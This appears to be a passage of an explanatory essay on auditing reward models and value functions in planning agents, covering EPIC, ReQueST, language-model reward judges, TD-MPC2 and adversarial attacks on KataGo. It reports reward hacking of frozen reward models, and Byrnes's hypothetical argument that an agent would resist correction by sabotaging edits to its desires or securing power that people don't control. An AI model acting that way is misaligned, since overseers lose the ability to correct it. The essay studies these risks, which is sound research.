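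The living room was worth 3 and is now worth 3 − 2 = 1. Plan B's score is still 1.62 + 0.81 × 1 = 2.43.

| Reward model | Value function | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.52 | 2.43 | A, scrub the kitchen |
| Shaped | Original | 3.52 | 4.05 | B, drive to the living room |
| Shaped | Retrained | 3.52 | 2.43 | A, scrub the kitchen |

Rescaling causes the same problem. Dividing every reward by 10 doesn't change which behaviour is best, but if the value function isn't rescaled too, plan A's score drops to 0.19 + 1.62 = 1.81 and plan B wins with 2.43.

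An engineer could go further and set the potential equal to the original value function in every state. The retrained value function would then be zero everywhere, and the reward model would contain everything the agent needs to rank its plans. The robot would make the same choices as before. An auditor who read only the reward models would find that the original robot's is a short rule about clean floors, while the modified robot's is a detailed map of which rooms are worth visiting.

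An auditor therefore can't interpret the reward model or the value function without the other, and also needs to know the discount factor, the planning horizon and which version of the reward the value function was trained on. An agent that plans on predicted reward alone, like PETS, has no value function to correct for reward shaping, so shaping that is harmless in theory can change what the agent does.

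According to Leike and colleagues, people who reward an agent by hand often teach a shaped reward function, and they may adjust their rewards to what the agent is currently doing. An owner shapes the reward, for example, by praising the robot for heading towards a dirty room as well as for cleaning it.

### Simplifying and comparing reward functions

If many reward functions are equivalent, an auditor may as well read the simplest. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search for the potential that makes a given reward function easiest to read. They try two standards of simplicity: rewards that are close to zero on most steps, so a reader can concentrate on the few that matter, and rewards that change smoothly over time. The method needs only the reward model's outputs, so it works on any kind of network.

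The method was tested on a 10 by 10 grid where the true reward was 1 in one corner and 0 everywhere else. When this reward was disguised with shaping, even with a random potential, the method recovered something close to the original. The method also recovered a reward for following a particular diagonal path.

Simplification helped much less with rewards that a network had learned. Jenner and Gleave trained reward models on simulated preferences and on demonstrations, and both kinds were still hard to read after simplification. The goal square was somewhat easier to see in the models trained on preferences, but those trained on demonstrations differed even more from the true reward. In mountain car, a task in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill, simplification made the learned rewards clearer, but they were still noisy.

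Jenner and Gleave conclude that the remaining noise is probably real error, because the same method had removed the shaping from correct rewards. An auditor can therefore stop looking for a hidden simple rule and treat the model as inaccurate. They also caution that a learning algorithm may behave differently with the simplified reward than with the original. The same is true of the robot's two-step planner, so an auditor of a short-sighted agent shouldn't assume that it will behave as the simplified reward suggests.

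Gleave and colleagues approach the matter by measuring how far apart two reward functions are. Their measure, EPIC, first removes any shaping from each function. Let $m(x)$ be the average reward for a step that leaves state $x$ by a random action and ends in a random state, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over random states. The cleaned-up reward is

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\,m(s') - \gamma\,\bar m$$

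If somebody raises the potential of $s$, the term $R(s,a,s')$ falls and $-m(s)$ rises by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two cleaned-up functions and converts it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues prove that it limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward, even in an untested environment. Watching an agent can't provide such a limit, though this one can be very loose. On a grid of 100 squares with five actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, if the comparison weights every conceivable transition equally, the limit is 8 million times the distance times the size of the reward. Leaving out impossible transitions tightens the limit considerably.

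Drawing states at random creates another problem. The average for the cleaning robot would include steps in which it goes from the kitchen to the garden in a single move, which a reward model trained on real journeys was never trained to score. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC therefore relies on inaccurate values from outside the training data. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of EPIC's type is "sound", which means roughly that a small distance can't always rule out a large loss relative to what was at stake. Research on such measures continues, including for cases where transitions are sparse (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, 2025).

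EPIC's main limitation for an auditor is that it compares one reward function with another. This works on a benchmark where the correct reward is known, but a household robot has no known correct reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned models and putting more trust in large groups that agree, since different methods reached similar results. But models trained on the same incomplete data can share a mistake, as with the dogs that never appeared alone.

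Comparisons with a known reward can also overstate a learned model's accuracy. The Atari charts that Leike and colleagues reproduce show a good match in some games and a poor one in others, but they average rewards over 1,000 timesteps. A model that assigned each reward a few frames too early or too late could still appear to match the known reward. It might badly mislead a planner that looks only a few steps ahead, because the timing error could move a reward into or out of the planner's horizon.

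### Asking people about events that haven't happened

People can give better feedback if they see unusual cases before the agent encounters them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes ReQueST, a system that generates such cases. It first learns a world model from random movements, then uses it to generate imaginary sequences of events. A user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the system trains several copies of a reward model on those labels.

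ReQueST generates sequences of four kinds:

- sequences on which the copies of the reward model disagree
- sequences with the highest predicted reward, to find behaviour that scores well but shouldn't
- sequences with the lowest predicted reward, to check what the model treats as unsafe
- sequences unlike anything the user has already labelled

The search for high scores is especially helpful to an auditor. It works like a planner's own search, except that a person inspects the results. If the cleaning robot's reward model gave its highest score to a sequence in which the robot covers its dirt sensor, the owner would find that sequence near the top of the results and could label it as bad before the robot tried it.

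In a navigation task, the reward model trained with ReQueST correctly identified every unsafe state, and a planning agent using it never entered one. Reward models trained with the earlier methods that Reddy and colleagues adapted for comparison identified no unsafe states, and agents using them failed 75% of the time. When the agent started from unfamiliar positions, ReQueST's final performance was at least double that of the earlier methods.

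However, the users in these experiments were simulated, and they always knew the right label and had no trouble understanding an invented scene. Reddy and colleagues include a setting that controls how realistic the sequences must be. If it is too low, people may not understand the sequences, and if it is too high, the system stops proposing the unusual cases that make the method useful. The world model also limits the search, because people can't label events it never generates.

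ReQueST's reward model is easier to read than most because it only sorts steps into three categories, each with a fixed reward that the designer chooses. An auditor can read those rewards directly. But the classifier that labels steps as unsafe is a set of neural networks, so the auditor has to learn from examples what it labels unsafe.

### Language models as reward models

Developers increasingly use a language model for scoring, which already encodes some knowledge of kitchens and cleaning and can be given a goal in words. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, compared several ways of doing this on 2,454 sequences of actions and observations they collected from five text environments, including household tasks, simple science experiments and online shopping. Each step had a correct score between 0 and 1 for progress towards the goal, and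 they used EPIC distance to measure how much the predicted scores differed from these.

Reward models trained on one environment did well there, but their error rose by an average of 138% in other environments. For a model trained only on shopping, the distance between predicted and true rewards was 0.242 on shopping tasks and 0.707 on household tasks, the value expected if the two were uncorrelated. Across all five environments, the models trained only on shopping or only on science had larger average errors than a naive "monotonic" baseline that needed no training. An auditor who had tested either model only on its own kind of task would have been far too confident in it.

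Asking a general-purpose language model to judge progress worked better, with an average distance of 0.322. Shen and colleagues' StateFactory got the best result without task-specific training, 0.297. It uses a language model to list the objects in each observation and their attributes, such as a mug whose location is "on the table". It makes a similar list for the goal, and a second model measures how close the two lists are in meaning.

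When StateFactory ranked the actions an agent was considering, the agent's success rate rose from 34% to 56% on household tasks and from 23% to 35% on science tasks. StateFactory was also combined with a learned world model and a tree search, but only in a preliminary case study.

StateFactory gives an auditor a list of objects and their attributes to read alongside the reward. If the reward is unexpectedly low, the auditor can check whether the list has the mug in the wrong place. The structure also improved accuracy. The distance fell from 0.57 when scoring raw observations to 0.43 with a plain-text summary and 0.30 with separate objects and attributes. This is some evidence that readable reward functions don't have to perform worse.

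But the models that write and compare these readable lists are opaque. A language model writes the lists, and an embedding model, which converts text into numbers that represent its meaning, scores how similar "on the table" is to "in the cabinet". Shen and colleagues found that a weaker embedding model raised the distance from about 0.30 to 0.45. The language model also revises the list of goals during the task, using the latest observation and action. On average, this lowered accuracy only slightly compared with using a fixed, correct goal. Still, an auditor who reads the user's instruction at the start doesn't know which goal the agent will be scoring against ten steps later.

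In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a model that handles both images and text to judge robot videos generated by a world model. They use the resulting rewards to train the world model, not to choose a robot's actions, but their work still shows what a careful judge of this type involves. The judge first describes the video without being given the task, which makes it less likely to report what was supposed to happen. It separately lists the task's requirements, compares them with the description, and checks doubtful points against individual frames and a motion-tracking tool.

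A fixed formula then turns the verdict into a reward:

$$R = (0.7\,T + 0.2\,P + 0.1\,V)(0.5 + 0.5\,P)$$

$T$ is the score for completing the task, $P$ for obeying physics and $V$ for picture quality. If the judge finds that the task has failed, or can't verify something essential, the reward is 0. An auditor can see from this formula that Li and colleagues chose to reward plausible partial progress above implausible success. For example, a clear video of a completed task with major physical defects ($T = 1$, $P = 0.25$, $V = 1$) earns 0.53, while a clear and physically plausible video of a partly completed task ($T = 0.45$, $P = 1$, $V = 1$) earns 0.62.

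An auditor can't tell from the formula when the judge will classify a defect as major. If the judge had classified the same defect as minor, the completed task would have earned 0.83 instead of 0.53. Li and colleagues developed 16 versions of the judge by testing it on 180 videos and revising its prompts, tools and rules. They say results on those videos don't establish how well the judge will generalise.

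Two existing reward models for video, when used to train world models, gave high scores to videos that hid physical errors behind blur or shadow, barely moved, simplified the background, or broke physical laws while appearing to follow the instruction. One video that hid its defects still scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality.

If a reward model contains a language model, it has weights that are hard to interpret, which is the problem the reward model was meant to avoid. Such a reward model still helps auditors, because its language model has a narrower job than a chatbot and people can question it about any scene. But to predict how it will judge an unfamiliar scene, they have to understand how a language model generalises.

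### Inputs that the agent has sought out

So far the auditor has mostly chosen the test cases, but a planning agent also searches for cases that score well, and it may find some that the auditor missed. This problem is central to Steven Byrnes's reply to LeCun, whose design gives an agent a fixed set of basic drives in its intrinsic cost.

Byrnes first argues that people may understand a drive without foreseeing what it will make the agent want. A programmer could implement hunger with a line or two of code that checks the battery level. An agent that can reason about people might work out that they could decide not to recharge it. It would then have a reason to win them over, or to secure a power supply they don't control. These motives come from combining the code with what the agent knows about the world, so an auditor who understands the drive perfectly could still fail the prediction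 test.

He also guesses that describing the human brain's innate drives would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps a few thousand. If he is right, an objective short enough to read in an afternoon can produce the whole variety of human ambitions.

Drives that concern other people are harder to write down. Byrnes considers how engineers would build the part of LeCun's cost module that responds to joy in nearby humans. They might show people video from the robot's cameras and ask them to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy or in pain. They would then train a network on the ratings, freeze it and install it in the module.

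According to Byrnes, the agent then faces two out-of-distribution generalisation problems. The frozen network has to score scenes unlike the ones people rated, and the critic has to estimate the future cost of plans unlike anything the agent has done. The agent makes both problems worse by searching for low costs. In his example, it discovers that films of happy people score well with the network, starts to make its own, and finds that certain strange textures score better than any real person could. Similarly, an agent that considers a wide range of plans will tend to pick those whose cost the critic has underestimated.

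Leike and colleagues reproduce an experimental result that supports the concern about the reward model. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model for an Atari game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. As training went on, the agent's score from the reward model rose while its real score in the game collapsed. That agent was learning a policy rather than planning, but a planner also optimizes for its reward model's score each time it picks the best of several hundred candidates.

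Leike and colleagues also say that extreme inputs are dangerous partly because many networks use components that continue in a straight line beyond the range of their training data. An input far enough outside that range can therefore receive an enormous positive or negative reward. Leike and colleagues recommend continuing to collect feedback while the agent learns, so that people can correct loopholes as the agent finds them. This conflicts with LeCun's requirement that the intrinsic cost never change. Freezing the cost prevents the agent from rewriting its own drives, but also preserves any mistakes in them.

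Several commenters on Byrnes's post thought he had overstated the problem. One pointed out that the cost module in LeCun's design receives the world model's internal description of a scene rather than raw video, which might make it harder to fool with odd textures. Byrnes agreed that this could reduce the first problem but said it would make the labels much harder to provide. People can say whether a face in a video looks happy, but they can't easily rate the list of numbers an agent currently uses to represent that face. The meaning of those numbers may also shift as the world model learns, while the network that takes them as input stays frozen.

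Another commenter proposed training networks to translate the internal descriptions into text, and slowing the world model's learning so that people could keep up with it. He thought the most general parts of the model might have to stay nearly unchanged for about five years at a time. This might work, but few developers would accept such a delay, and an auditor would also have to trust the translation networks.

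The commenter also argued that people should ignore the components' labels and pay attention to the architecture and training methods, because the critic and the actor would probably develop specialised world models of their own, and values and planning could leak into the world model. Byrnes disagreed. Even if the world model and the critic are each "a big mess of a trillion uninterpretable floating-point numbers", he wrote, it matters that there are two of them and that engineers know where each one is, what it does and how it learns. He therefore accepts much of the argument from location but denies that this makes the agent's wants predictable.

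Byrnes considers penalising the agent for unfamiliar plans, which would keep it closer to the cases that people have checked. He sees some promise in this but expects the obvious versions would prevent the agent from learning or inventing anything new. In a footnote, he suggests that if people could understand the trained critic well enough, they could directly compare what attracts the agent with what the designers intended, and would no longer need the intrinsic cost to be perfect.

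## How much of the agent's choice comes from the value function instead?

An auditor who understood the reward model perfectly would still know only part of how a planning agent scores its plans. The rest of the score comes from the value function, which the agent learns from experience and which can be wrong even when the reward model is right.

The cleaning robot scrubbed the kitchen (plan A, 3.52) partly because its value function rated the living room only 3. If the rating had been 5, driving there (plan B) would have scored 0.81 × 5 = 4.05, and the robot would have left the kitchen dirty even though its reward model was unchanged and correct. Any rating above about 4.35 would have had the same effect.

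### Learning values from later values

The obvious way to learn what a state is worth is to let the agent carry on from there and add up the discounted rewards it earns. That can take hundreds of steps for a single measurement. Most value functions for robots learn by bootstrapping instead, which replaces the long wait with the agent's own estimate for the next state. After a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ that earned reward $r$, training moves the estimate $V(s)$ towards the target

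$$y = r + \gamma V(s')$$

Suppose the robot drives from the hallway into the living room and receives no reward on the way. If the living room has a rating of 3, the target for the hallway's rating is 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. One step is enough to update the hallway's rating, and over many steps the value of a distant reward spreads back to the states that lead to it.

Errors spread back the same way. If the living room is wrongly rated 5, the target for the hallway becomes 4.5, even though the reward for the drive was correct. The robot can't fix the hallway's rating until it has spent enough time in the living room to learn what it earns there.

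Hansen and colleagues take precautions against this in TD-MPC2, their agent for simulated robots. They train five value functions at once, use the lower of two randomly chosen estimates in each training target, and compute the targets with a slowly changing copy of the networks. In the standard version, each value function has exactly as many parameters as the reward model, so auditing the whole scoring system would mean examining five more networks of that size.

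With a longer planning horizon, the agent would need the value function less but rely more on its world model. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022), which introduced TD-MPC2's predecessor, starts training with a horizon of one step and lengthens it gradually, because the world model is inaccurate at first and its errors would otherwise dominate the planning.

### The share of reward beyond the horizon

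A simple case shows how much the planner leaves to the value function. Suppose the agent earns the same reward $r$ at every step, forever. The rewards inside and beyond a horizon of $H$ steps are then

$$\text{inside: } \; r\,\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma} \qquad\qquad \text{beyond: } \; r\,\frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

If the reward is a constant $r$ at every step, the total discounted reward is $r/(1-\gamma)$, and the value function supplies the share beyond the planning horizon $H$, which is $\gamma^H$. With a discount factor of 0.99, this share is 97% for a horizon of 3 steps and about 60% for 50 steps. The planner would have to simulate at least 69 steps for the reward model to supply more than half of the total.

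TD-MPC2 plans 3 steps ahead. Hansen and colleagues set its discount factor from the length of the task, and keep it between 0.95 and 0.995:

$$\gamma = \frac{T/5 - 1}{T/5}$$

On DMControl, a set of simulated tasks such as walking and running, an episode has $T = 500$ decisions and the discount factor is 0.99, so the value function accounts for 97% of the reward if the reward is constant. On the robot-arm tasks of Meta-World, $T$ is 100, the discount factor is 0.95, and the share is 86%.

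These figures depend on reward being constant. A three-step planner gets its whole score from the value function if the first reward is 20 steps away, but a correct value function adds nothing to the score if the only reward comes at the next step.

The agent's choice also depends on the differences between plans' scores, not their totals. If every plan ended in a state with the same value, the value terms would cancel and the reward model would determine the choice, despite supplying only 3% of the score. An auditor therefore can't treat the value function's 97% share of the score as the share of decisions it determines.

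Still, a small error in the value function can change the agent's choice. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the best possible state is worth 100, while three steps of reward can add at most 2.97. If the value function overrates the state at the end of a three-step plan by 3.1, about 3% of the scale, that error can outweigh the largest difference the reward model could make within the plan.

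Such errors do occur. *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) finds that TD-MPC2 persistently overestimates values, and more so on tasks with many joints to control. It also proves that planning reduces an agent's dependence on accurate values to at most $\gamma^{H-1}$ times what it would be if the agent acted on the value function alone. The paper uses this result to explain why TD-MPC2 does well on some tasks despite its overestimates, but at TD-MPC2's settings the factor is 0.98, which guarantees a reduction of only 2%. Another possible explanation is that overestimates do no harm when they raise every plan's score equally.

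Newer agents still split the objective between a reward model and a value function. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) uses the sum of predicted rewards and final value "as the objective for the planner". An auditor who treated the reward model as the whole objective would miss most of what the planner maximises.

### A game with a perfect reward

In robotics, it is hard to attribute a bad choice to the value function alone, because the reward model and the world model may also be wrong. The board game Go avoids this problem, because the rules determine exactly what follows from each move, and a program can calculate the reward, a win or a loss, from the final board.

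KataGo, a Go program, has a neural network that outputs a policy, which gives the probability of each next move, and a value function, which estimates the chance of winning. KataGo plays games against itself and trains the value function to predict who wins them. Game results are more direct training targets than those used in bootstrapping, which are the value function's own estimates for later positions.

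When KataGo chooses a move, it builds a tree of possible continuations. For each move $c$ it calculates the average estimate over the $n$ positions it has examined after that move:

$$\bar V(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \hat V(x)$$

$\hat V(x)$ is the value function's estimate for position $x$, or the true result if the game has ended there. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) explains that, with a value network, the search doesn't have to simulate every game to the end. The reward therefore has no direct influence on a move until the search reaches a finished game. This average has no discounting, so $\gamma^H$ is 1, and in the middle of a game practically the whole score is an estimate.

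Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for positions where that estimate fails. They trained an adversary program by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but not the weights. It used the network to predict KataGo's replies when planning. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then moved on to stronger versions and deeper search as it began to win.

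The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary. It got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy only), with the passing rule | 1,048 | 100% |
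| 4,096, with the passing rule | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096, without it | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million, without it | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million, without it | 50 | 72% |

When it searches 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than any human player. At 10 million positions, a move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware. The adversary searched only 600 positions per move, and its training used about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It also loses to human amateurs.

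For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's value function put its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate then fell sharply, often one move before the adversary captured the ring. An observer who knew KataGo's exact reward and that KataGo was the strongest program available would have predicted a win every time.

People can also exploit the weakness. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a professional unbeatable. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against.

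The KataGo case doesn't completely isolate the value function. The policy shares the network's earlier layers with the value function and steers the search, so it may keep the search away from moves that would reveal the danger. The search also has to assume how the opponent will play, and KataGo assumes the opponent evaluates positions as it does. But the 99% estimates were wrong about the board itself, and we can explain them without the policy or that assumption.

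### Attempts to repair the value function

If the problem were only a lack of suitable examples, more training should fix it. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions with rings on the board as the starting point for a small fraction of its training games. The new networks soon beat the original adversary almost every time. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new adversaries against these networks and tried two further defences of their own.

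In one defence, researchers spent nine rounds training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and then training the adversary to beat the latest KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information only between neighbouring points at each layer, with a vision transformer, which doesn't have that restriction.

| Defence | Attack | Positions the defender searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
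|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 network | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| The same network | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 network | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final adversary of the series, ring attack | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same defence | New adversary, ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| The same defence | The same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
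| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences had some effect. After nine rounds, the new adversary usually beat a shallow search but almost never beat a deeper one, and its training had stopped making progress. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. But every defended program lost most of its games to at least one new attack at some top-human or superhuman level of play, and the attacks generally took much less computing power than the defences.

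Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring that changed its size, its position or the stones inside it. These differences are minor to a human player, who can defend against every variation equally easily, but the networks had to learn each one almost from scratch. The gift attack, which is of a different kind, gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit in a position where a rule against repeating earlier boards stops it from taking them back.

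### A different goal or a mistaken belief?

One way to describe these results is that KataGo's objective is to win, but it overestimates how safe its rings are. Another is that its effective objective differs from its stated one, because it favours positions that its value function rates highly, including some with rings that will be captured.

The best evidence for a mistaken belief comes from a comment by David Wu, KataGo's creator, on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. A group of stones survives as long as it has at least one liberty, an empty point next to it. Wu suggests that KataGo's network counts liberties by passing totals from stone to stone. This gives the right answer for a group that branches like a tree. In a large ring, the totals can keep circulating, so the network may count the same liberties two or three times and rate the group as safe.

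Wu supports this with edited positions. When he broke the ring but left the surrounded stones inside it, the misjudgement disappeared. He was more than 70% confident in the general account. He also attributed the error partly to convolutional networks. The vision transformer's defeat is evidence against that, though Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They consider self-play, in which the system practises only against itself, a likely remaining cause. Wu's other explanation, that large vulnerable rings are too rare in ordinary games for the network to learn about them, fits both sets of results.

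KataGo also responds to information as a mistaken player would. With more search, it judges the decisive positions more accurately and loses less often, and its estimate falls when the capture is imminent. A program that valued rings for their own sake would keep rating them highly after detecting the danger.

One can argue that KataGo's effective objective includes safe-looking rings rather than winning alone. Its value function predicts its moves near a ring better than the assumption that it will play to win. The faulty preference also persists through millions of simulated positions and returns in new forms after retraining.

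The passing attack shows how readily people wrongly attribute an agent's behaviour to a different objective. KataGo would have won many of the games it lost by passing if they had been scored under the rules human players use, and some observers concluded that it was playing by human conventions. Wang and colleagues reject this explanation because they had switched off KataGo's optional human-like features and used the rules most common in its training.

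On balance, the Go results look more like a mistaken belief. KataGo's value function has one definite meaning, the chance of winning, and more search, more training or a few more moves all make it more accurate. Calling the error a mistaken belief makes no difference to the prediction test, because the auditor had a perfect reward function and would still have forecast the wrong result. It does matter for the change test, because the engineer has to retrain the value function. Editing the reward, which was already correct, would not fix KataGo's errors with rings.

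The distinction is harder to maintain for an agent whose task has no final result. Suppose the cleaning robot is in the hallway beside its charger, and its value function wrongly rates the hallway 5. Sitting still for two steps scores 0.81 × 5 = 4.05, and a cleaning plan scores 3.52, so the robot stays. If it is still learning, each idle step gives it a training target of 0.9 times the current rating. With full updates, the rating falls to 4.5 and then to 4.05. Sitting still then scores 3.28, so the robot goes back to cleaning. If the engineers have frozen its weights, the robot makes the same choice at every step and never leaves. The error began as a false prediction about reward, but it affects the frozen robot's behavior in the same way as a preference for the hallway would.

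### Checking the value function against the reward model

Supporters of explicit reward models can reasonably reply that a value function is a prediction of the rewards the reward model will give, not a separate statement of what the agent should want. An auditor who has the reward model can therefore test whether the prediction is right.

The most direct test is a simulated rollout. The auditor starts the world model in the living room, lets the agent act for a long time, adds up the discounted rewards and compares the total with the value function's estimate of 5. If the total is about 3, the estimate is wrong.

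Rollouts have to be long to be informative. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a constant reward, the auditor must simulate 299 steps to capture more than 95% of the discounted total, which is about a hundred times TD-MPC2's planning horizon. Over that many steps, a disagreement between the two totals may come from errors in the world model rather than in the value function.

That problem doesn't arise in Go, because a program can simulate every game to the end without error. KataGo's training is in effect an enormous series of rollouts. Those rollouts missed the rings because they started from ordinary games, where Wu estimates that large vulnerable rings occur less than 0.1% of the time. After the developers began some games with rings already on the board, Wu reported a dramatic shift in the value estimates for many of those positions. So rollouts can expose this kind of error if someone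 knows which positions to start from.

The agent's own behaviour also affects which errors an auditor finds. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tests TD-MPC2's value functions on episodes from a much stronger agent controlling a simulated running dog. A version trained without planning badly underestimated the good episodes and gave them all almost the same value, probably because its training had included nothing that successful. Training with planning made the errors much smaller, but the estimates were still too low. An auditor who used only the weaker agent's own episodes would have had little chance of noticing these errors, because those episodes don't contain the states it undervalues.

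A cheaper test is to calculate the Bellman error, the difference between the two sides of the bootstrapping equation for a single step:

$$\delta = V(s) - \left[r + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

An auditor can check a value function by measuring its Bellman error, which is zero everywhere for a perfect value function, apart from chance variation. The check doesn't need a long simulation, and the auditor can use recorded steps instead of the world model. But *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that the Bellman error is a poor guide to how wrong the values are.

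One reason is that errors on the two sides cancel. Suppose the value function overrates every position in the living room by 2 and is right about the rest of the house. For a step within the living room, the left side is too high by 2 and the right side by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the Bellman error is only 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would be 0.02. The step from the hallway into the living room has a Bellman error of 1.8, but the robot takes hundreds of steps inside the room, so an average would hide it.

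The other reason is that the auditor has a finite number of recorded steps. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that infinitely many wrong value functions can then satisfy the Bellman equation exactly. If the records include the drive from the hallway into the living room but nothing afterwards, ratings of 2.7 for the hallway and 3 for the living room give a Bellman error of zero. So do 4.5 and 5, or 45 and 50, because the records link the two ratings to each other but not to any reward.

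TD-MPC2's training already reduces a version of this error, so measuring it on the training data mostly confirms that the training worked. Measuring it on new data is more useful. A large error is still a sign that something is wrong, but a small one is weak evidence that the values are right.

An adversarial search found the fault in KataGo. An auditor could adapt this method by training a second program to steer the agent into states that its value function rates highly but that turn out badly. The second program looks for the starting points itself, so the auditor doesn't have to know where to begin. But the search takes a lot of computing power. In the nine-round defence of Tseng and colleagues, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as training against them. A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence that there is no fault, since KataGo's many users had played it for years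 without noticing the rings.

### Where the agent's desires are

Steven Byrnes thinks that in some agents the value function is better described as the agent's desires than as a set of predictions. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he defines desires as everything that leads an agent to choose one possible action over another. Desires must be part of the mechanism that makes the choice, so an agent doesn't have them just because it behaves as if it did.

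Byrnes describes an agent built somewhat like a human brain. It learns a world model, a model of its immediate rewards and a value function, but it can't query the true reward function about events that haven't happened. For example, it can find out the true reward for stubbing its toe only by stubbing it. When the agent plans, it therefore scores its options using only the learned reward model and the value function. The true reward function corrects them afterwards, when an outcome is better or worse than they predicted.

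Byrnes compares this to an agent with a little demon in its head that edits its desires. The demon sees the rewards but doesn't understand the world, so it works by rules of thumb. When something turns out unexpectedly well, the demon makes whatever the agent was thinking about at the time more desirable. Byrnes concludes that such an agent is generally trying to do something, but generally not to maximise its reward.

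Credit assignment also stops once the rewards are no longer surprising, so the first idea that predicts a reward well tends to keep the credit. For example, a child who has learned to love sweets doesn't start loving certain brain signals instead after learning that they accompany the sweets. Similarly, the cleaning robot's value function might give high ratings to the living-room rug because the rug has always been dirty. As long as the rug stays dirty, the rewards aren't surprising, so nothing corrects the value function for valuing the rug instead of the cleaning.

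Auditors have another reason not to rely on consistency checks. Byrnes notes that such an agent could detect a disagreement between its reward model and its value function and change either one to match the other. If it changed the reward model to fit a mistaken value, the two would agree but both be wrong. Only rewards from outside the agent can bring them back in line with what the designers wanted.

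A mistaken value should probably count as a goal when the agent would protect it from correction. KataGo can't do anything about its own training, so its errors last only until somebody corrects them. An agent that understood its situation might resist. Byrnes expects that, by default, such an agent would sabotage the process that edits its desires, because most aims are easier to achieve if they don't change. The robot would then protect its inflated rating for the hallway, and describing that rating as just a mistake would no longer help predict what the robot does.

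Byrnes makes this argument about hypothetical agents and offers no experiment that tests it. It applies less to a planner that scores imagined outcomes directly with a reward function its programmers wrote. PETS has no value function, so it has no desires in this sense apart from that reward. The argument applies much better to agents like TD-MPC2, where the reward model is learned and the value function supplies most of a long-running reward.

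Byrnes suggests making these desires less opaque by splitting the value function into perhaps dozens of learned "assessment functions", each of which predicts one consequence of a plan, and combining them with a short formula that people can read. He believes the brain does something similar. One assessment might predict whether a plan will lead to eating a lot, and the formula adds points for this when the body is hungry and subtracts them when it is full. For the cleaning robot, separate assessments could predict how much dirt a plan will eventually remove and how much battery power it will use. An auditor could then compare each prediction with what happened, and see from the formula how the robot weighs dirt removal against battery use. Byrnes says he has no particularly good plan for choosing the assessments or training them.

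## Where is the objective when a trained policy chooses the actions?

Planning takes a lot of computation because the agent has to simulate and score many plans before each action, whereas a policy needs only one pass through a network. Developers therefore often use a planner's results to train a policy that acts without planning. Researchers call this amortisation because the planning is done during training and the computation it takes is spread over later decisions. The policy doesn't use the reward model when it acts, so an auditor has to find out how much of the objective the policy learned in training.

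### LeCun's two modes

LeCun's proposed agent can choose actions in two ways. In Mode-2, it plans with its world model and cost module. In Mode-1, a policy module maps the perceived state directly to an action. The cost module still scores the current state in Mode-1, and the agent stores that score for later training but doesn't use it to choose the action.

The agent has only one world model, which can work on one task at a time, but it can run several specialised policies at once. To train a policy, the agent first plans in Mode-2 and records the best actions it finds, $\check a_t$. It then adjusts the policy $A$ to reduce

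$$\sum_t D\big(\check a_t,\; A(s_t)\big)$$

where $D$ measures how far the policy's action in state $s_t$ is from the planned one. In slides for a colloquium, LeCun (2022) calls this "Compiling Mode-2 into Mode-1". The trained policy can then act alone, or it can supply a first draft of a plan for Mode-2 to improve.

The policy is trained only to reproduce the planner's actions in the states where the planner ran. Suppose the cleaning robot's cost module penalises heat, but the oven was cold throughout training. The planner would have steered around a hot oven, but the policy had no examples of this, so it may drive straight past one even though the cost module still correctly penalises heat.

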